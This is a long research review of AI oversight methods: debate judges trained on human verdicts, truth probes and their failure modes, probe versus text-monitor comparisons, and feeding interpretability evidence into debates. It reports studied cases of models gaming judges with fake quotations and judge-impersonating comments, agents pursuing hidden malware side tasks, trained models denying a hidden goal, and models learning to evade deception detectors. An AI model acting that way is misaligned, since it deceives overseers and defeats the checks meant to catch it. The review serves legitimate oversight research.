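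Each training step pushes f towards its target in proportion to the distance between them. (Strictly, this holds for the number the model converts into f.) Under plain finetuning, the target is the label, 0, and the distance is 0.8. At its full weight, α = 0.75, the confidence loss hardens the model's own prediction to 1, which raises the target to 0.75 and cuts the distance to 0.05. The reader's mistake then pushes the judge only one sixteenth as hard.

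Suppose the model has learned from other transcripts that people favour the more fluent speaker, and starts with f = 0.2. Its prediction hardens to 0, the target is 0, and the confidence loss reinforces the mistake. The same happens if the fluent argument has persuaded the model itself. The formula strengthens whatever the model already predicts, whether that is the truth or the reader's choice.

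Timing also matters because α starts low and rises during training. Until α passes 0.5, the label outweighs the model's own prediction, so the target in this example stays below 0.5. If f falls below the threshold during that time, the hardened prediction switches to 0 and the rising α locks in the error. A single label has little influence, so the outcome depends on how often fluent wrong arguments won across the training set and how easily the model can recognize the pattern.

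The formula can also override a correct label from the reader. If the label is 1 and the model starts at 0.3, the target is only 0.25. The confidence loss therefore helps only if the model is right more often than the reader when they disagree.

A judge that has learned to predict readers' verdicts is a human simulator applied to debates, and it would score very well on any test graded against human verdicts. To find out whether it had trained such a judge, a team would need debates where readers chose wrongly and the correct answer is known from another source.

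### How good the human verdicts would be

Carro and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how many wrong verdicts such a training set might contain. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them, in three turns of at most 100 words. They divided 507 human participants among five conditions. In each condition, about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

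Individual participants were 57.6% accurate after a debate, so more than four in ten training labels would be wrong if they came from judgments like these. The errors would also tend to follow people's prior beliefs, which makes them easier for a student model to learn than random errors.

Using readers' confidence can yield more accurate verdicts from the same people. A confidence-weighted vote among several readers reached 65.3% accuracy. Letting readers discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0% in the pooled data. A cut-off of 85 gave 75.0% but left barely a quarter of the verdicts. A judge trained on that quarter would probably learn mostly from debates that people found easy.

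The five proprietary models used as judges, by contrast, already chose the correct statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers gave each model a true general belief in half the runs and a false one in the other half. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the debate.

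| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |

The starting values in the last column are near 50% because the models largely followed the belief they received. Debate corrected some of the misled Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, raising accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, but for GPT-5.2 this accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too sweeping given the Gemini result. Three of the gains in the table were statistically significant: GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective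 but to give it up for sufficiently strong reasons, so they may have kept their answers partly because they were following the first instruction.

The results were worse for small judges. Gemma-3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates, even without an assigned belief. This counts against prompting a small model to judge, but it doesn't show that training a large one on human verdicts would go better. On questions like these, the large models contain much more knowledge than the people whose verdicts would train them. Training on those verdicts could elicit that knowledge, or it could teach the model the beliefs that misled the readers.

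### Describing the reader to the judge

A team could try to prevent the second outcome by telling the model how reliable each verdict is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. For a debate judge, the description might be "one non-expert with five minutes" for some verdicts and "three specialists with the documents" for others. When the team uses the judge, the prompt would describe an ideal reader.

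Neither of the two small experiments involved debates. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on political responses with four different slants, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased text, it was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. Randomly assigned labels did not help. However, Llama scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels only limited the damage from the slanted data.

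The second experiment is closer to judging. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for approving one. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers when tested with a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, compared with 47.9% without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve. Rejecting a wrong answer already earned a higher reward whenever s was below 1, so many training cases rewarded honesty.

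Human verdicts may include no such cases for the kinds of question where every available reader is fooled. The judge would then have to extrapolate from the difference between poor and good readers to a reader better than both. It might still be predicting a person's opinion, though that of a more expert person.

### Debaters that adapt to the judge

The judge learns from debates by models that have not yet trained against it. Once its verdicts become their reward, the debaters start to produce whatever it scores highly. If the original readers trusted speakers who quoted a lot, and the judge learned to favor such speakers, the debaters will quote more and may eventually invent quotations. The judge would have had little chance to learn to penalize invented quotations, because the original transcripts contained few of them.

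In the mathematics experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic regularly fabricated quotations and the judge was easily swayed when researchers removed the judge's hidden reasoning and limited it to 50 words. With the standard judge and no critic, solvers learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions within the first third of training. A critic without a word limit won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

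In runs with a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The researchers' explanation is that a model can exploit the same flaw in a judge on every question but has to solve each problem separately.

All of this happened with a prompted judge. Arnesen and colleagues had more encouraging results with a finetuned judge, although they never updated it on transcripts from the debaters they were training. As those debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters' win rates with this judge and with a GPT-4o judge that had not been finetuned had a correlation of 0.98, so they were not just exploiting one judge's quirks. For consultants, who had no opponent, the correlation was 0.51 and the judge became no more accurate. An opponent therefore seems to limit the drift. But the debaters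 had only eight billion parameters and the judge's one disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story, so the pressure on the judge was mild.

The obvious remedy is to collect new human verdicts as the debaters change and retrain the judge on them. This requires more of the human labour that the method was supposed to save, and it works only if people can tell when the new arguments are misleading.

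A few uncorrected errors could also do disproportionate harm. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, analyse debaters who propose an answer, exchange arguments and receive a verdict, but never find out the true answer. They don't know the judge's rule, only a set of rules that contains it. Let d be the smallest number of wrong answers that a deterministic strategy can guarantee when every verdict follows the rule. If k verdicts are corrupted, there are sets of rules for which every strategy gives on the order of k × d wrong answers. A learner who sees labels directly, k of them wrong, can keep its mistakes to about

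k + √(k × L) + L

where L measures the difficulty of the task. Ignoring constant factors, with k = 50 and both d and L equal to 20, the first figure is 1,000 and the second about 100.

In one of their examples, every question has the same unknown answer, and each debate consists of one of four possible pairs of arguments. The judge's rule gives the right verdict for three of the pairs and the wrong verdict for the other, and the pair it gets wrong varies from question to question. If nothing else goes wrong, verdicts favour the right answer, and the debaters can find it after fewer than nine mistakes on average.

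Suppose a third of the verdicts are corrupted and name the wrong answer regardless of the arguments. If the misleading pair is random, a verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so it carries no information and the debaters do no better than guessing. With ordinary labels, two thirds would still be correct, and a majority vote would give the right answer. In debate, some verdicts are misleading even when the judge follows its rule, so fewer additional errors are enough to make the verdicts uninformative.

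These are worst-case results for debaters who cooperate to learn the answer and know nothing except the set of possible rules. A pretrained model knows much more, which is why the students of Burns and colleagues could correct some of the labels they were trained on. The theorems also concern what debaters can learn from a faulty judge, and don't establish how many faults a judge trained on human verdicts would have. Lechner and colleagues do find that competition itself can make debaters less accurate. In one constructed case, competing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

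### The judge as an independent validator

Leike also suggested keeping the weak-to-strong model out of training. A team would train its main model by some other form of oversight, then use a reward model trained on human labels to evaluate the result. He didn't mention debate here, but a debate judge could also evaluate the main model by ruling on debates about its answers. If debaters aren't rewarded for winning the judge's approval, they aren't trained to exploit its weaknesses. The debates could still differ from those the judge was trained on, because the main model is more capable than the models that wrote the training debates.

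The protection weakens if the team keeps revising its model until the judge approves. If the judge passes 5% of flawed models and the team submits twenty flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the verdicts are independent. The real figure would probably be lower because successive versions of a model are similar, but the team would still be selecting for the judge's approval, as it would if it used the judge as a training reward, only more slowly.

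The judge's usefulness as a validator also depends on what it has learned. A judge that has learned to predict readers' choices can find answers that people would reject if they had time to read the debates, which is useful when there are millions of answers, but it can't find errors that would fool those people. Before relying on the judge, a team could test whether it catches such errors by planting known flaws in a set of answers and counting how many it finds in the answers that human readers approve.

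## Checking elicited answers with probes and features

A judge trained on people's verdicts tends to approve mistakes that would have fooled those people. A team can also check answers with a probe, which doesn't need those verdicts. The probe can be trained on questions so simple that nobody gets them wrong, or without any labels, and its input is the model's activations rather than anyone's arguments. After the strong student answers the hard questions, the probe scores each answer, and the team looks more closely at those with low scores.

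### The procedure

1. The team trains a probe. It can use statements that people can check, such as "The city of Paris is in France", or a method without labels, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS).
2. It picks the layer of the model whose activations the probe will read.
3. It runs the model on each hard question together with the elicited answer, records the activations at the last token and computes the probe's score.
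4. It sets a threshold, and the probe flags every answer that scores below it.
5. It acts on the flags. It can discard a flagged answer, pay an expert to examine it, or give it less weight as training data.

A probe can give misleading results if it is trained on the wrong layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true statements about the locations of cities from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they scored true negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", lower than false ones, as if they had learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". The problem went away in the middle layers. A team that chose its layer by accuracy on simple positive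 statements would have missed it.

Another rule is to pick the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and chose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that, around that depth, a direction that "not" reverses still explained as much of the truth-related variation as the direction that works for sentences with and without "not". Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on ordinary mathematics problems, a choice that requires correct answers to those problems.

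The threshold for flagging answers raises a similar problem. Without known correct answers, a team can choose how many answers to flag, but it can't tell how many of the flagged ones are wrong.

### What a probe does to the error rate

Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions, 850 of them correctly. The table shows what remains after three probes flag answers. Each probe flags 20% of the correct answers, but they differ in how many wrong ones they flag.

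| Share of wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Answers left | Wrong among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 170 | 90 | 740 | 60 (8.1%) |
| 20% | 170 | 30 | 800 | 120 (15.0%) |
| 10% | 170 | 15 | 815 | 135 (16.6%) |

The probe that catches 60% of the errors nearly halves the error rate, from 15% to 8.1%. With a catch rate of 20% the check adds nothing, and below that it makes the remaining answers worse. In general, if a probe flags a share d of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, the odds that an unflagged answer is wrong are

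(odds before the check) × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

so the check helps only if d is larger than f.

A useless probe is hard to recognize from its flags alone. The probe in the middle row flags 200 answers, and experts who check them will find 30 real errors, which makes the probe look useful. They would also have to check some unflagged answers to see that the error rate is the same among those.

Better probes also can't raise d past a certain limit, because a probe reads what the model represents, and the model may be mistaken. If the student believes 60 of its 150 wrong answers, even a perfect probe of its beliefs catches only the other 90.

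Bao and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on real answers. They trained a probe on simple factual statements, had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each, and kept the answers that the probe rated more likely true than false. The filter kept 80.3% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that it removed only about 35% of the wrong answers, along with 7% of the right ones, so about four in five of the removed answers were wrong. The model had no weak-to-strong training, and a simpler filter, such as keeping the most frequent of the 20 answers, might have worked as well.

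Most studies of probes don't choose a threshold and instead report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the probe in the top row of the table has an AUROC of about 0.78.

### Stress tests

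Canavan and colleagues examined what methods find without labels for the task itself. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, without further training as assistants. Each method got unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. Besides CCS and the probe trained on comparisons of numbers, they tested a probe based on principal component analysis (PCA). For each question, it takes the difference between the activations for the "True" and "False" versions, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. They also tried prompting without a probe, including a method that has the model label some examples, adds those labels to the prompt and repeats the process.

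The datasets tested the methods on three challenges: a property more prominent than truth, far more training examples of one class than the other, and questions without an answer.

#### Properties that compete with truth

One dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many school math problems. The researchers added a line in which a professor endorsed one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods run on the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Odd punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the model represents the professor's opinion more prominently than punctuation or tense. A student that defers to professors would then give wrong answers that the probe also tends to mark as correct.

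Methods also detected the wrong feature in datasets without a planted cue. One dataset contained statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about factual correctness, the output of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the political labels better than the factual ones. On comments from a news site, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt was about explicitness. The PolitiFact result is more worrying than the one with the professor, because a real set of hard questions could easily contain a political slant that nobody has thought to look for.

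#### Training sets with few bad examples

CCS has a problem when nearly all of the student's answers are right, because it first subtracts average activations. If every claim in the training set is correct, every version ending in "True" is true and every version ending in "False" is false, so the subtraction should remove information about truth along with information about the last word. CCS and PCA did get considerably worse on mathematics problems when all the training solutions were correct. By the same reasoning, they should have failed when all the solutions were incorrect, but they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising, and the argument is evidently incomplete.

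For a more realistic case, they used sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini had written these in an earlier experiment while either doing an administrator's task or secretly trying to download and run a dummy piece of malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the number-comparison probe, which does not use the skewed training set, told the two kinds apart with an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller model, where CCS with a balanced training set reached 0.75.

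It is surprising that a direction learned from comparing numbers helps detect malware at all, but an AUROC of 0.87 is modest for this job. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags 20% of the safe sequences would catch 77% of the malicious ones, and one that flags only 1% would catch 23%. With an AUROC of 0.67, thresholds with the same false-positive rates would catch 41% and 4%. The data may also have made the task easier. More than half of the safe sequences contained at least one step written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did, so a method could improve its score somewhat by recognizing the weaker model's writing.

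#### Questions without an answer

Some questions are beyond the model or have no correct answer, and a good check would give answers to them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as a claim that the right to bear arms deserves recognition as a basic liberty. For this test they used the 70-billion-parameter model. They measured relative confidence, the share of the variation in all scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

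½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of mathematics scores, P is the set of political scores, and μ is the average of each set. The result is 50% if the two sets have the same distribution, and 100% if every political claim's score equals the average mathematics score.

No method without labels for the task reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. When the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a value under 60% means that the political scores vary at least two thirds as much as the mathematical ones. Such a probe sorts value judgments into true and false almost as firmly as it sorts mathematical claims. Some methods instead failed by separating the mathematics from the politics, partly because the test mixed such different material.

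#### Combining labels and consistency

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for doing better. The first was to train one probe on both kinds of information, with the loss

L = L_CCS(hard questions, no labels) + λ · L_CE(easy questions, with labels)

where L_CE is the cross-entropy on the easy labels and λ sets how much they count. The hope was that CCS would find what is prominent in the hard questions, while the easy labels would rule out properties unrelated to truth.

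The second idea was to combine 128 or 256 weak predictors, either random directions or the leading PCA components. In the consensus-weighted version, predictors join the ensemble one at a time. Each gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. In the version weighted by easy labels, each predictor's weight depends exponentially on its AUROC on the easy questions, so a predictor with an AUROC of 0.8 counts about 20 times as much as one at chance.

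Both ideas helped in some cases. Ensembles were more robust to some of the competing properties, as the PolitiFact result shows. But no combination worked reliably. On the computer commands with the large model, every combination that learned from the skewed training set did worse than the number-comparison probe alone. Adding unlabelled data from the real task can therefore hurt a probe that already transfers well. Consensus weighting also has the problem that it rewards agreement among the predictors, which can agree on political leaning as easily as on truth.

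The study included no weak-to-strong training or other finetuning, so it shows how well probes and prompts recover the truth from an unfinetuned model, but not how well they catch a strong student's errors. Finetuning changes a model's activations, so a team would also have to decide whether to read the activations of the student or the original model. One advantage of the original is that the weak supervisor's mistakes have not affected it.

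### From easy questions to hard ones

In the stress tests, the one good result on malicious commands came from easy-to-hard generalization. Poulis and colleagues tested how far this generalization goes by making tasks harder without requiring new facts. Their simplest statements place one city in one country. Harder statements give the number of cities in a list that are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

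The model therefore had usable information about the longer lists, but finding it required labels for those lists, which a team with uncheckable questions wouldn't have. In the 1,000-answer example, again assuming bell curves, an AUROC of 0.82 would reduce the error rate from 15% to about 7%, while 0.57 would reduce it only to about 14%. The same happened with arithmetic, where a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

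Bao and colleagues had found much better transfer. On exam questions from 57 subjects, their probes trained on simple statements generally beat probes trained on the exam questions. The two results are compatible if transfer depends more on how many steps a question takes than on how obscure the facts are. An exam question often asks for one fact that few people know, whereas counting makes the model keep track of intermediate results. With a million-line program, it would have to keep track of far more of them. However, the harder statements in the newer study were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline.

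Probes may work better on larger models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This was a weak test, because any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success. The results are still consistent with the rise from 0.67 to 0.87 on malicious commands. Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the trouble with counting might shrink in larger models.

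The wording of the prompt can also change which direction best separates true from false. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. A team should therefore train its probe on text in the same format as the student's answers.

Probes can also fail to transfer between kinds of falsehood. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but did not detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types in models before assistant training, which is another reason to consider reading the original model. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but the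 team has to include sycophantic examples in the training data to find it.

### Probes compared with monitors that read text

A team could instead have a second language model read the student's output and look for problems. This takes far more compute than a probe, and it is the obvious standard to judge a probe against. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues compared the two on a large scale. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model contradicts something it has just read or said, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. This training material was far more varied than a list of number comparisons, and detection was still improving at the largest training size.

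Their main tests involved agents, models that carry out computer tasks over many steps. Some agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The text monitors saw the agent's messages and actions but not its private reasoning. The table shows the share of steps each monitor caught after the side task had begun, on tasks from the BashArena benchmark. Each threshold was set to flag 1% of innocent steps.

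| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | none |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

These figures make the probe look further ahead than it is. On the Qwen agent, its AUROC was 0.980 and Haiku's was 0.976, so overall they ranked the steps almost equally well. They differed mainly at strict thresholds, where a text monitor's coarse scale of 0 to 100 puts it at a disadvantage. Nemotron caught nothing in its own transcripts because it gave the maximum score to just over 1% of innocent steps, so no threshold met the target. On another benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught more than any probe when Kimi K3 was the agent. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same steps used for the test, which a team monitoring a new agent could not do. The rates are for each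 detector on its own, so they don't show whether a text monitor would catch the steps that the probe misses.

The probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, not honest mistakes, so they can check only some of a student's wrong answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to checking elicited answers. They asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Then they added a hint, presented as an answer key, that pointed to a different option, and collected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They tested whether the probe could distinguish these from responses where the hint agreed with the model's own answer.

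In Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, their most complex probe did this almost perfectly, but so did a method that needs no activations. The researchers asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". The two methods also performed about equally on eight models that had learned to hide a goal, with a median AUROC of 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the question. Probes did clearly better on the agent tasks. A team checking short answers should try the question first, as a baseline for any probe.

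A probe's output can depend on the role a model is playing, as one of the eight models shows. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these false denials, at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt said the customer was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model does not "believe" it has the hidden goal. If so, a team that probes its student only under test conditions may learn little about the answers the student gives elsewhere.

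### Acting on a disagreement

Experts are expensive, so a team may want another automatic check between the probe and the expert. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a different purpose, to spot conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B scores every conversation. The system sends those with scores closest to the median to a text classifier, then averages the two scores. The probe uses about a millionth as much compute as the larger classifiers.

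At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text classifier detected 55%. Combining the two methods did better than either alone for the same computing budget. Even adding classifiers weaker than the probe helped, so McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the two methods make different kinds of errors. That is probably right, but averaging can help whenever the errors are not identical, so the gain doesn't show that the errors are unrelated.

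Before using the routing rule on elicited answers, a team would need to change it to also send a random sample of confidently approved answers to the second check. The rule currently sends only the uncertain cases, which saves money when the probe's confident scores are reliable. But if a probe has learned political leaning or a professor's opinion, its worst errors may be confident ones, and these would never reach the second check.

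Sparse-autoencoder features might help explain why a probe passed or flagged an answer. The experiments described here relied on probes, so they provide no evidence that features would catch more errors. A team could check which features were active when a probe approved a set of answers. If a feature associated with expert opinion was active in most of them, the probe may have been tracking expert opinion instead of truth. That inference would depend on people having interpreted the feature correctly.

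## Putting evidence about model internals into the debate

A team could also use probes earlier, while two models are still arguing over an answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme of this kind. It adds cross-examination to an ordinary debate, so that a debater can question a copy of its opponent restored to an earlier point in the debate. Each debater also gets tools for inspecting the internals of its opponent's copy, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous reasoning.

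No published experiment appears to have given a debate judge evidence about model internals. The case for and against the scheme therefore rests on argument and on experiments with related setups.

### One exchange, move by move

Suppose again that the million-line program contains a backdoor. Bob has pointed to the function that opens a network connection, and Alice has replied that no other part of the program calls it. With cross-examination and inspection tools, the exchange could continue as follows:

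1. Bob restores a copy of Alice from the moment of that reply and asks whether any code assembles the function's name while the program is running. The copy answers no. It hasn't seen the later turns, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them.
2. Bob runs a truth probe on the copy's activations at the end of the answer and gets a score of 0.04. He also finds an active feature that researchers have labelled "indirect function call".
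3. Bob shows the judge both readings and argues that Alice knows about a hidden call.
4. Alice objects that the probe learned from short factual statements, and that Bob's own question would have activated the feature.

The judge can use the two readings differently. The probe score is evidence about Alice's beliefs, which may be wrong. The feature gives the judge a place to look in the program. If the judge asks for the code that assembles function names and finds the call there, it no longer has to trust either reading. Otherwise, it has only Bob's interpretation of Alice's activations. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the code and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, recommends checking whether a judge treats a critique as a reason to verify or as testimony. The same advice applies to readings of a debater's internals.

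One of Hubinger's two doubts about whether training would produce honest debaters is that one debater has to defend the less likely answer, and so has to make arguments it doesn't believe. A tool that detects disbelief would flag this debater even though the debate requires those arguments. The judge could use the flag as a clue to which answer is right, but the verdict would then depend on a lie detector much more than on the arguments. To separate this permitted deception from the dangerous kind, Hubinger suggests requiring that a debater care only about the current debate, though he concedes that this might be hard to enforce.

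His second doubt is about the training signal. Debaters have to learn how to inspect another model, that inspection can win debates, and what bad behaviour looks like. Examples of a debater catching deception seem to require deceptive models, which the scheme is supposed to avoid producing.

Rewarding debaters for exposing each other also penalizes whichever debater gets exposed. That debater can respond by becoming honest or by learning to produce activations that interpretability tools misread. *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against a deception detector in a realistic coding environment and found that some learned to hide their deception from it.

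### Where the evidence enters

In Hubinger's design, the debaters choose which readings to cite. The judge first has to trust that a cited reading is genuine, which software can check. Kenton and colleagues used a program to compare each quotation with the hidden article and mark exact matches as verified, and they prompted the judge not to trust the rest. A debate system could likewise rerun Bob's probe on the saved activations and mark the score as verified. This would confirm that the score is genuine, but not that the probe works on answers about computer code. Bob's opponent can challenge him on that, which is the main advantage of letting the debaters choose the evidence.

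This arrangement depends on the debaters remaining opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Neither would then cite the readings that expose the other. Current debate training also makes such evidence hard to use. The judge's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* states that nobody has access to tools and tells the judge to reject a solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it.

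Alternatively, the system could run the same probe on every answer and show the judge the score beside the transcript. Debaters could then no longer pick favourable readings or withhold damaging ones. But the judge would have to trust the team's choice of probe, layer and training data, and the debaters could not argue about what the score means unless they saw it too.

A judge who has seen the probe's score no longer gives a second opinion. Suppose the probe is right in 80 of 100 debates and the judge always follows it. They then agree in all 100, including the 20 where both are wrong, so the team learns nothing from their agreement. If the judge follows the score only sometimes, the team can't tell which verdicts came from the arguments. The same problem arises when debaters cite probe readings.

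If the team applies the probe only after the verdict, the judge doesn't have to trust it, and the team can compare two separately formed judgments, though they may still share errors. But the judge then can't follow up a useful clue, such as the feature that pointed to indirect calls. A team could avoid most of this problem by recording a first verdict based on the transcript, then showing the judge the readings and recording a second. The team can use the first verdict as a separate opinion and the second as the better-informed decision.

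A judge may not gain much from seeing a probe's score. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a competition to detect lying models, reports that a small trusted judge reading only text did better than expected. Probes worked fairly well in single scenarios, but outside their training data they could pick up signals unrelated to the conversation. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, proposes measuring how much a monitor improves when given access to a probe. Debate could be tested in the same way, by comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the score.

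### An auditor who cites irrelevant evidence

The closest experiment gave internal evidence to an auditor working alone. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write reports on 60 passages from documents about AI governance, varying the supporting evidence while keeping the passage and instructions the same. Some evidence packages contained notes on the passage, while others contained readings from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, including labels of sparse-autoencoder features and the words predicted from its intermediate layers.

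The auditor cited 10.1 pieces of evidence per report when it received the internal readings, compared with 3.9 when it received notes on the passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Correctness was almost the same (4.60 with internal readings, 4.68 with notes), but grounding, which measures how well claims are tied to the text of the passage, was much lower with internal readings (3.25, compared with 4.52). Misuse of evidence was higher with internal readings in all 60 cases. When the auditor received both kinds of evidence, it scored about the same on correctness and grounding as with notes alone, and its reports were slightly more useful. The combined package was much larger, so Yoo treats the result as a lead for designers and not as proof.

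The most worrying result came from a control in which the auditor received internal readings from the wrong passage. It still cited an average of 9.7 pieces of evidence per report. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could work out the answer from the passage itself, then cite irrelevant readings as support.

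It also preferred the evidence that was easiest to read. When given the full set of correct internal readings, it cited 93% of the available feature labels but only 3% of the records showing how changes to the model's internals affected its output. This is a bad sign for debate, because a label such as "deception" is probably more persuasive than a table of interventions, even when the table is better evidence.

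The experiment is a harsh test in some ways. The passage contained everything the auditor needed, so readings from another model had little to add, and a model with seven billion parameters is a weak auditor by 2026 standards. There was also no opponent to point out that the evidence was irrelevant. Repeating the wrong-passage control in a debate would show whether an opponent notices the irrelevance and whether the judge takes the objection into account.

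### Tools that describe activations in words

Judges would find it easier to use a sentence about a model's internals than a list of scores. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about a model's activations. It is usually the inspected model with a small set of added weights. Bob could give it Alice's activations and ask whether Alice expects the function to run. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one that describes an activation in English and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. Both tools can confabulate, meaning they add plausible details that are not in the activations.

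Confabulation matters especially when debaters offer competing descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructing model could be used to decide between them. The original description produced a better reconstruction than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When another model changed a single claim, such as by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", the original produced the better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with 50% for guessing.

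This happens because the autoencoder's training gives a description a high score if the second model can rebuild the activation from it, and one false word hardly affects the result. On average, a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a harmless paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees. Two debaters who disagreed only about the important detail could therefore not settle their disagreement by running the reconstruction.

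This result comes from one autoencoder for a model with seven billion parameters. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, though some could be confabulated. The test covered only facts about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. Claims about what a model believes or plans, which debaters would most want to make, remain untested.

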